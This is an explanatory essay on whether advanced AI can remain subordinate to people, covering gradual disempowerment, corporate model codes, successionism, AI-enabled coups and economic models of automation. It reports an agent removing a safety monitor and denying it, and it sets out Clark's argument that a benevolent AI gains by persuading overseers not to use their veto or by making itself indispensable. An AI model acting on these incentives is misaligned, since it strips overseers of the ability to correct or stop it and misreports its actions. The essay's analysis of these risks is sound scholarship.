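# Whether advanced AI can stay subordinate to human purposes, and which futures are plausible

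## What it would mean for AI to stay subordinate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does intellectual work, such as reading, planning, calculating and writing programs. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then adjust to answer questions and carry out instructions. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which choose their own intermediate steps and act through other software with little supervision. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. This includes systems that far exceed people, usually called superintelligence.

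AI systems are subordinate if they serve goals that people set and can revise, and if people can correct or stop the systems. A system that pursued a goal its makers chose well in 2026, but that nobody could redirect in 2040, would not be subordinate even if it had never disobeyed an order. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what people want. An aligned system may not be subordinate, since a benevolent system beyond anyone's control might do what people want for as long as it shared their aims.

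### Obedience, authority and ends

Debates about subordination often treat three questions as one. The first is whether the system obeys, meaning that it follows instructions, stays within its permissions and stops when someone halts it. Experiments can test this, at least in part. The second is whom it obeys. An army of machines that carried out every order of one general would be perfectly obedient, but everyone else might have no say. The third is whether people still set the ends that the system serves, a power they can lose even if the system obeys and no tyrant controls it.

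Suppose a health ministry uses an AI system to divide its budget among hospitals. In the early years, officials check each recommendation against their own calculations and send some back. As the system improves, they find fewer mistakes, and the ministry does not replace the people who could do the calculations when they retire. Ten years later, the minister still signs every allocation, the law still names her as the decision-maker, and the system would stop at once if she told it to. But she cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, so she has no grounds for refusing any, and nobody at the ministry could do the system's work if she switched it off. She has lost her influence over the budget even though the system still obeys her and she is the right person for it to obey.

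*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how many reasonable acts of delegation can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, until people keep their formal authority but no longer have effective influence. Across a whole society, this would be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them step by step, without a revolt.

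Delegation alone is weak evidence that people have lost control, though. Ministers have always signed papers they could not have written, and patients take medicines whose chemistry they do not understand. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this. On their account, meaningful agency requires that people can, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, contest decisions and change the arrangement. It does not require them to supervise every action or understand every component. The imagined ministry would meet this standard if an independent audit office could still find errors, or if a rival system and a trained staff stood ready to take over.

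### Grades of loss

People could lose their position to different degrees. In relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure their basic needs. Collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology and institutions that a civilisation depends on, though many people may survive it. Extinction means that no humans remain alive.

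Sienicki and Sienicki argue that ranking these outcomes on a single scale leaves out whether people can recover. They look separately at biological survival, the capacity to run a civilisation and human agency, and ask whether the loss of each is permanent. A catastrophe that killed a great many people would still be recoverable if the survivors kept enough knowledge and coordination to rebuild and govern themselves. But a rich and healthy population that had lost its influence, and every realistic means of regaining it, would have suffered a permanent loss without any disaster. Relative disempowerment that nobody can reverse may therefore be worse than absolute disempowerment that lasts ten years.

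A short formula shows what follows for prevention. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and let E be any of the permanent losses: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss once the catastrophe has happened. Governments can shrink the first term by preventing disasters or by preparing to recover from them. The second term covers losses that arrive quietly, as in the ministry, and a policy aimed only at disasters may leave it untouched. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula and make no forecast. What they offer is a burden of proof. Evidence that AI could do severe harm does not establish that the harm would be permanent, and whoever claims permanence has to explain why people could not rebuild, or could not take their decisions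 back.

Part of what is at stake is flourishing, a life that goes well as a whole, which includes health, meaning, character and relationships as well as income and pleasure. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and on some views a comfortable population that decided nothing for itself would not be flourishing.

### An old worry

The fear that machines will come to rule people is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter entitled "Darwin among the Machines". It applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to engines and clocks. Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals, with people breeding and tending them, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to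 treat people kindly. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, but he was a satirist, and it is hard to know how seriously he meant this. He did have a serious reply to anyone who called it impossible, which was that people must then already be in servitude, because they depended on machines too much to give them up.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), shifted the worry from evolution to politics and then to engineering. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he thought machines were helpless by themselves but feared that one group of people would use them to control the rest. He also warned against handing responsibility to a machine that learns, since nothing obliges it to decide in ways that people would accept. By 1960, when he wrote the essay "Some Moral and Technical Consequences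 of Automation", some game-playing programs could beat the people who had made them. He reasoned that if a machine may act too fast for people to intervene before it finishes, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He doubted that anyone could have a perfect servant, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and gave the example of the clever Greek slave who ran his Roman master's affairs.

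### Positions today

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft and said he wants very capable systems that remain "a subordinate, controllable AI", a goal Wiener thought doubtful. He would control them mainly by steering them towards single domains, such as medicine or energy, and restricting how far they act on their own. He acknowledges that because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people would have to contain and align it repeatedly, in every laboratory and country, and that he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring account of how to do it. He also concedes that less safe designs may develop faster, so a careful company cannot solve the problem alone.

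Keeping an AI system narrow helps most with obedience, because a diagnostic system with few permissions has few ways to exceed them, but it does less to preserve human judgement. Suleyman's own main example is a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of a leading medical journal's published case challenges. He reports that human doctors solve about 20 per cent at most. A doctor who solves one such case in five would struggle to overrule a machine that solves more than four in five, and she may end up approving diagnoses she can't assess.

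In September 2026, Microsoft turned this aim into a draft code of conduct for its own models, which bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It still describes containing, controlling and aligning superintelligence as among the greatest challenges humanity has faced (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*).

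In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models face situations their instructions do not address, and so need to understand what people intend and value.

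A model that interprets a user's intentions may begin to replace them with its own judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's answer to this risk. When a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it must not treat its guess about what they will think later as a decision they have already made. The updated spec also requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

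In its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks the parties its models should obey. The company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that only the Spec can contain instructions of the highest rank. This is in tension with a reason OpenAI had given for having a Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which the company published in March 2026, rejected AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them, and OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees, but the company still makes the final decision. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around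 five core values* (2026). Constantin adds that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Mowshowitz also complains that the revision plays down older guidance that the model should love humanity, as if that were a matter of style. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, would consider it nearly all that matters. He told a conference in August 2025 that the industry had the relationship between people and AI backwards. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes his parody of the prevailing view: "We've got to be dominant, and they've got to be submissive." He said this would not work with systems much more intelligent than people.

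*'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Hinton's argument that a capable agent, whatever its task, will soon develop the subgoals of staying in operation and gaining more control. Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, and he concludes that developers must build something like a maternal instinct into AI.

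Intelligence may not give an AI control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may excel at mathematics or software but have little influence outside the setting where people use it. Its influence also depends on its permissions, its access to other systems and how long it runs, and they deny that every capable AI must seek power. Hinton's argument applies more strongly to agents with wide access than to the narrow systems that Suleyman prefers.

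Even if Hinton's remedy worked, it would not make AI subordinate. A baby's crying moves its mother, but the baby does not choose her aims and cannot correct or dismiss her. People in that position might be safe and well loved, but they would have no authority. The remedy also may not last. In 2025 Hinton expected most caring systems to keep their instinct because they would not want people to die. *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he was questioning whether such a drive could endure in systems able to change their own code. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists that same month in calling for a global body to contain AI, so he does not rely on care alone.

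Successionists reject the aim all these people share, a future with humanity safely in it. They think AI should replace humanity, or at least that people should welcome the replacement when it comes. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), pictured intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would seek their own fortunes while their aged parents faded away. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines through reward), argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that the handover is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. The moral case for this position is that value lies in minds and what they achieve, whatever their species, and that keeping abler minds in permanent service would be wrong.

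Opponents reply that the people now alive have not agreed to be replaced, and that nobody knows whether the successors would have any experiences or carry on anything people care about. The dispute also affects how outcomes are graded. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction as a permanent loss because they assume humanity's prospects would end with it. They grant that anyone who accepts successors as a continuation would have to define continuity and revise the classification. A convinced successionist would count lasting subordination as the failure.

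### How capable AI is in December 2026

These questions concern technology that already exists. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and more than a billion people use it. But skill at one kind of task does not guarantee skill at another. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a high score on a reasoning test does not establish that a system can plan reliably, use tools or complete an action.

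How much this progress threatens subordination also depends on the means of control. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can bring about at time t and what developers, governments and other institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. The formula is shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed measure. It is still a useful reminder that safeguards can remain more than adequate while the gap widens, and that the gap may already be too large even if it has stopped growing.

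### Two families of futures

In one family of futures, AI combines with economic or ecological crisis and leaves people poorer, fewer in number or without influence. In the other, people change their idea of a good human life, ask different things of their machines and institutions, and so keep AI in the service of human purposes. Other futures are possible. Good engineering or firm laws might keep AI subordinate without any change in people's values, and a prosperous society could drift into relative disempowerment without a crisis. Some critics reject the comparison for reasons like these.

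Very different kinds of evidence bear on the two families. An argument can show that a path is coherent without showing how likely it is. Economists use models to derive wages or growth from stated assumptions, so the results are only as reliable as those assumptions. Scenario exercises produce internally consistent accounts of how the future could unfold, which are not forecasts. Researchers can use controlled experiments to measure whether present models obey and what their users do, but later systems may behave differently. Records of accidents, jobs and energy use cover what has already happened, mostly with systems weaker than those in dispute. Surveys and votes record what people say they want, which they may not act on.

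## The argument that people could lose influence without an AI revolt

The imagined health ministry lost its influence over the budget through a series of sensible decisions, without a disobedient machine or a tyrant. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the same could happen to whole societies. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe, they note, involve either people who misuse AI or a system that seizes power abruptly, perhaps after deceiving its makers. They argue that humanity could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to it without either of these, as AI improves in small steps and people and companies follow ordinary incentives.

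Kulveit and colleagues published a version later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing a view rather than reporting results. They ran no experiment and offer no probability of their own, so their case depends on whether each step of the argument holds.

### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing about them guarantees this.
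2. People keep them that way explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of alignment in one makes the others worse.
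6. If they drift far enough together, people become disempowered and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Votes and purchases could lose influence even if the laws that protect them stay the same, because most explicit controls depend on those in charge needing something from the people who use them. A strike works because the employer cannot do without the strikers, and a boycott works because the company wants the lost sales. A government that ignores an election risks unpaid taxes, idle offices and soldiers who stay in their barracks. Once AI can do the work, people keep the right to strike or vote, but those in charge lose less by ignoring them.

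Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. The lack of such an example also weakens their case, because only partial cases can provide evidence of what happens when a whole society stops needing its members.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. These shares overlap because the first measures how money is spent and the second measures who earns it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude from them that the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. For example, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want an income, and she can pay for it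 mainly because someone else wants her work.

Earlier machines left this circle intact because they took over single tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. AI could take over that judgement too, which would leave displaced workers without a more demanding job to move into. Companies would have strong reasons to switch, because they can copy an AI system for the price of the compute, run it all night, and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. A company that required human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals. People who expect a profession to disappear will also be reluctant to spend years training for it, which makes its automation more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they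 compete with AI alone.

In relative disempowerment, labour's share of income falls towards zero while people live comfortably on investments or state payments. More and more of the economy's output goes to AI operations, such as building data centres, and GDP may grow quickly throughout. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues describe a strange poverty in which entertainment and pleasant drugs are plentiful but people cannot afford some necessities.

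The American figures do not prove that household spending would collapse if wages did. Households also spend dividends, rents and pensions, and if they owned enough of the machines, they could still do most of the spending without earning wages. Economists have formally modelled whether wages would collapse at all.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process. Beliefs, customs and stories compete for attention, and the ones that spread best survive, whether or not they benefit the people who hold them. Until now they have needed people to carry them, which limited the harm they could do, because a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and now have a handful.

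AI could remove this limit if it wrote, circulated and selected cultural material itself, because an ideology could then keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it. AI could also test variations of this material much faster than people can develop defences against them, as people slowly did against spam and online propaganda.

The paper's only real-world case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would then adopt Sydney's manner after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of a cultural pattern that persists because machines reproduce it easily. They accept that it did little damage. People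 also did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating.

They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous artists in North America, who have better tools and a wider audience than their ancestors had, but whose cultures have little influence in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while remaining marginal.

People would still be the audience, and those with money could refuse culture that harms them. But culture also shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it has some influence over what they later choose. The old limit was never strict either, since it worked over generations and did not prevent religious wars or genocide.

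### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. A state has reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers, and to extend political rights if it needs a willing army. Even a dictator relies on officials and police who may refuse an order. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

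AI could weaken each of these ties. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, automated surveillance and weapons could replace people who might refuse orders, and software could draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to follow. Governments would have reasons to allow this, including cheaper administration and fear of falling behind other countries.

Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens, are the closest existing parallel. Their rulers can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. Norway, however, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and remained a democracy after oil made it rich. This suggests that dependence on taxpayers may matter more for creating such institutions than for keeping them. But Norway still needs its people to work and to staff the state,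 so it is only a partial test of the argument.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes another process, this one inside government. Policy myopia is the habit of focusing on conspicuous but minor problems while neglecting serious, less visible ones. Each time a decision bypasses people, officials lose some of their ability to judge the next one, as in the imagined ministry. The paper treats the result as permanent, but lost expertise alone would not make it so, because a government that noticed in time could train people again.

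### How a loss in one system spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, states and public opinion can harm one another as easily as they can correct one another. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both legislation and attitudes to smoking.

A remedy for one problem can also create another. If wages disappear and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI, people keep their incomes but come to depend on the state's goodwill just when the state needs them least. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many citizens might become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead.

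In an imaginary country, an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI, cuts its premiums and takes customers from its rivals, which soon do the same. Over fifteen years, AI takes over most office work. Income tax receipts fall, so parliament taxes the AI companies and pays every household an allowance. Nobody goes hungry, but the treasury now relies on four companies for revenue instead of millions of taxpayers.

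The same companies run the assistants that give most people their news and advice. They adjust the assistants to keep users satisfied, without instructing them to lie, and warnings about dependence rarely satisfy users. Eventually a party wins an election by promising to put people back in charge of important public decisions. The treasury's AI correctly forecasts that this would reduce tax revenue and therefore the allowance. The companies mention that they could move abroad, and a general strike would stop almost nothing. The government drops the plan, to the relief of most voters.

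In this story the economic loss weakened the state, the companies' cultural influence made the dependence seem normal, and the state then failed to repair the economy. Every AI system did what its operator asked. But parliament could have given households shares in the companies instead of an allowance, or acted in the fifth year, when a strike would still have hurt. Anyone making this argument has to explain why people would miss such chances.

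### Owners, advisers and coups

People could lose their wages and still keep their wealth. If AI did all the work but owned nothing, the income would go to the people who own the machines. They could have AI invest on their behalf, and governments could tax the proceeds. Such a society might be extremely unequal, but some people would still be in charge of it.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments needs the state to keep enforcing her claim to them. Early wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

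People can also keep legal title to something after they lose control of it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he decides nothing about them. But English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed in 1649 after losing a war against Parliament, and James II fled an invading army in 1688. A transfer of power to AI that followed this pattern would be much closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

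Another objection is that if everyone had a truthful AI that pursued their interests, it would notice that they were losing influence, warn them and help them resist. Duvenaud credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with raising an objection of this kind, which the paper had not directly addressed, and admits that it may be right. But he is unsure that these AIs would cooperate, since an adviser can be entirely loyal to one person and still fail to reach an agreement with everyone else's advisers. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace, or they might find cleverer ways of committing themselves to threats. The main question for him is whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and he does not claim to know the answer.

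He also compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but other humans care only about their own growth and can put all their effort into it. The representatives slowly fall behind, and the monkeys end up selling the forest. The analogy leaves out an important advantage people have. They design AI and decide what it may own, whereas the monkeys had no say in what humans were like.

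Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. A world full of aligned systems could hardly disempower people against their will if the word means doing what humanity would want after careful thought, but the danger remains if it means doing what a developer or operator approves. Duvenaud describes a government that deploys an AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others about the national interest, so its instructions are muddled, and factions compete to rewrite them. The AI ends up serving the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Duvenaud, and writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution, even for worlds that avoid the other dangers.

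Some people think handing decisions to AI could be good. A wise and well-meaning AI might govern better than selfish and poorly informed people, and keeping it out of power would then be a serious loss. Matthew Barnett, responding to Kulveit when the paper appeared, suggested that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret what industrialisation did to the aristocracy. Duvenaud asked whether a related proposal, that people widen their moral circle to include AI, was just "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". Barnett's example is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats' descendants could take jobs and vote in the society that replaced theirs. People can also delegate to a better decision-maker and keep it subordinate, as long as they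 can take the decision back.

Another worry is that a few people could use AI to seize power before a gradual loss of human influence had run its course. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has focused on this risk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways it could happen. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could hide a loyalty in systems that others trust, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. Davidson shares an important premise with Kulveit and colleagues. He told 80,000 Hours that industrialisation rewarded countries with educated and free populations, and that AI will probably reverse this.

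If a few rulers kept control of well-aligned systems, nearly everyone would lose their influence, but humanity as a whole would not. The rulers would also have clear reasons to prevent their own displacement and would be few enough to negotiate, so the disempowerment of literally everyone is less plausible than an oligarchy. Duvenaud grants that the paper perhaps should have covered power grabs. But he argues that the more slowly things change, the less difference there is between grabbing power selfishly and pursuing growth to avoid being outcompeted, and he asks whether founding a company or a political party counts as a power grab. The distinction still matters for prevention. A country can guard against coups by checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and dividing access to them, but those measures would not have helped the imaginary country with the allowance.

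A slow process should also leave time to respond. People could wait until the danger was clearer and then use better AI to deal with it. But they would respond through strikes, elections and public debate, which the argument predicts will weaken along the way. Whether waiting is safe depends on how early the signs appear and how hard it is to act on them. Duvenaud expects that people may be fine if coordinating is easy, but that if it is hard, they could lose influence "with eyes wide open".

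### Conflict and the "social singularity"

The people in these scenarios delegate, invest and negotiate, but they rarely fight. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, treats this as a serious omission. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and an earlier scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, lesser harms from AI, including manipulation, surveillance, security failures, economic disruption and violations of rights, accumulate and wear down society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. This is more abrupt than gradual disempowerment, in which institutions might keep running smoothly without serving anyone.

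Jedlička objects that both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm leads to more harm. Real societies also have balancing feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it. He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that they depict technology advancing by its own logic while people only watch.

This description of Kulveit and colleagues goes too far. They discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance, and argue that these would often fail or shift the burden. They also believe that people can still intervene. But Jedlička is right that conflict plays little part in their account, which treats revolution mostly as something an AI-equipped police force could prevent.

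Jedlička wants scenarios to allow for how people interpret events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a wave of redundancies may matter more than whether AI caused it. People who share an interpretation can organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over the use of AI, and activists have held hunger strikes to demand that companies stop developing the most advanced systems. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people it has displaced. He adds that many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier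 victims of automation.

Countries would also diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. Early choices can become hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

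His own concept builds on the technological singularity, a supposed threshold beyond which AI development would transform everything. A social singularity is a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by people expecting that threshold to be near. It could happen even if the technology never arrived. For example, a government might nationalise its AI companies, or a mass movement might shut down data centres, because people believed superintelligence was a year away.

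This makes it less plausible that people would lose influence smoothly, but it doesn't show that they would keep it. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often brief. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people. The same strike would achieve much less against a studio that didn't need them, so resistance has the best chance while AI is still a poor substitute. Conflict could also speed up the loss of influence if a frightened government responded with automated surveillance. National differences may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit AI could fall behind those that don't, which would leave the strongest economies where people have the least say.

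### A single well-meaning system

Competition does much of the work in gradual disempowerment. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar end state without it. Aaron Kingsley Clark, of Eastern University in Pennsylvania, considers one capable AI with a harmless goal that it regards as settled. It sees no chance that people would improve either the goal or its methods by stopping it. In simplified form, what it can expect to achieve is

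X − pL,

where X is what it would achieve if left alone, p is the probability that people override it, and L is what an override would cost. Whatever the goal is, reducing p brings the system closer to it.

If an AI system's goal is human welfare, killing people would defeat that goal, but making them less likely to use their veto might not. The system could persuade its overseers not to intervene, or make itself so useful that nobody would dare to switch it off, so people would still have a veto but never use it. Clark notes that Isaac Asimov had already written a story about machines that quietly limit human interference for humanity's own good.

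Clark argues that harm to its overseers may not deter a benevolent system from capturing them, because overseers are usually a tiny part of the population. If welfare simply adds up across people, and only the captured overseers suffer, the harm cannot exceed their share of the total. Under his simplifying assumptions, the harm deters the system only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that capturing them would recover. Clark gives no figures, but if capture would recover 1 per cent of the goal in a world of eight billion people, at least 80 million people would have to hold the veto to deter it.

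The argument depends heavily on its assumptions about welfare. If governing oneself is part of a good life, capturing a few overseers harms everyone they represent, and the total harm is no longer small. The argument also fails for a system that expects to make mistakes and values correction, because such a system would have its own reason to keep the veto working. Clark accepts that it is unclear how many AI systems would treat their goals as settled, and that a system with an incentive to act will not necessarily do so.

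His argument therefore supports Kulveit and colleagues less than its resemblance to theirs suggests. Clark's problem could remain under a world government that had abolished competition between companies and states. Competition could also lead to gradual disempowerment even if AI systems welcomed correction.

### What would count against the argument

Some of the premises can be checked against evidence now. The claim that AI replaces people, instead of making them more productive, would look doubtful if AI matched people at most intellectual work but the labour share stayed near 60 per cent for a decade or two. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking that share, along with AI's share of GDP. A fall in the labour share would not confirm the rest of their argument, because people could make up the loss through ownership.

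They also assume that anyone who keeps people in charge will be at a competitive disadvantage. It would count against this assumption if companies that required human approval for major decisions held their market share against more automated rivals for years. Researchers could compare such companies using another measure from the paper, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. If requiring human approval put companies at little disadvantage, they would face little pressure to abandon it.

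The claim about implicit influence is harder to test because no country has reached the situation it describes. Rentier states offer a partial test, and more cases like Norway's would count against the claim. Stronger evidence against it would be a country where AI had replaced most paid work, but the government still changed policy when public opinion changed and respected civil liberties when this was inconvenient. Rising incomes would not refute the claim, because people could become richer while losing relative influence. Testing it therefore requires measuring influence directly.

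Cases in which a society noticed a loss of human influence and reversed it would help test whether such losses spread from one system to another. For instance, a parliament might restore human judgement in the courts, and the reform might survive lobbying and public indifference for ten years. One such case would show that recovery is possible, and repeated cases in different countries would undermine the claim that losses in one system cause losses in others.

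Duvenaud's crux about cooperation may be the easiest to study in advance. Researchers could give rival negotiators capable and loyal AI advisers and see whether they reached lasting agreements more often than negotiators without them. If they did, even in disputes where each side stood to gain by cheating, that would greatly strengthen the objection that aligned AI would help people save themselves.

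## Economic models of a world that no longer needs human work

Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero if AI replaces people at work. Wages could still hold steady while this happens, if other income grows fast enough. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) sets out a model with this outcome. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who specialises in automation, joined Anthropic's economic advisory council in May 2025.

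### Why the labour share can vanish while wages hold up

Restrepo assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit. In his model, computers can do physical work by controlling machines. For work that involves social interaction, he supposes that enough compute can make up for the absence of a person. He suggests that someone with anxiety might not insist on a human therapist if she could consult a tireless system that knew her perfectly and could do everything the best therapists do.

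AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but doing so may not be worthwhile, because compute used for one job is unavailable for another. Restrepo therefore divides work into two kinds. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, either the economy cannot grow without limit or the value of an additional unit of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics, decision-making and defence. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount and a moderate price while everything else grows. He suggests hospitality, literature, design, judicial work and academic economics as examples.

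In the model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work because compute can grow while the human workforce is fixed. If only people produced energy, for example, the rest of the economy would grow until a shortage of energy held it back, and it would then be worthwhile to use compute for energy too. People therefore would not keep the bottleneck work they are relatively best at, even though trading countries specialise in this way.

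From that point, human work and compute simply add together. Let *a* be the compute needed to do what one person does in a year. Hiring that person frees *a* units of compute for other uses, so her work is worth exactly as much as *a* units of compute. Let H be the whole workforce measured this way, Q the stock of compute, and A the output from each unit. If doubling every input doubles output, then

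Y = A(Q + H).

In this version, all work is bottleneck work. Including supplementary work adds another term, which stays bounded as compute grows. Before AGI, production needed both people and machines, so more machines made human skill more valuable. After AGI, more machines increase output without making anyone's work more productive.

The wage is A × *a*, the value of the compute that a worker saves. If it were higher, employers would switch to compute, and it stays above zero because compute is still scarce. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable. The labour share is H/(Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows.

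In a hypothetical village, 100 working people together contribute 1 unit, worth $4 million a year, while the village's compute grows from 1 unit to 99.

| Units of compute | Total output | Income from compute | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 million | $4 million | $40,000 | 50% |
| 9 | $40 million | $36 million | $40,000 | 10% |
| 99 | $400 million | $396 million | $40,000 | 1% |

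In the last row, the villagers' incomes depend on who owns the compute. If they own it equally, each receives $3.96 million a year on top of a $40,000 wage. If one villager owns it all, he receives the full $396 million and the other 99 live on their wages alone. If a company elsewhere owns it, all 100 live on their wages. Output and wages are the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from a labour share of 1 per cent whether people are rich.

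It does show how much bargaining power their work gives them. A general strike would cut the village's output by half in the first row and by 1% in the last.

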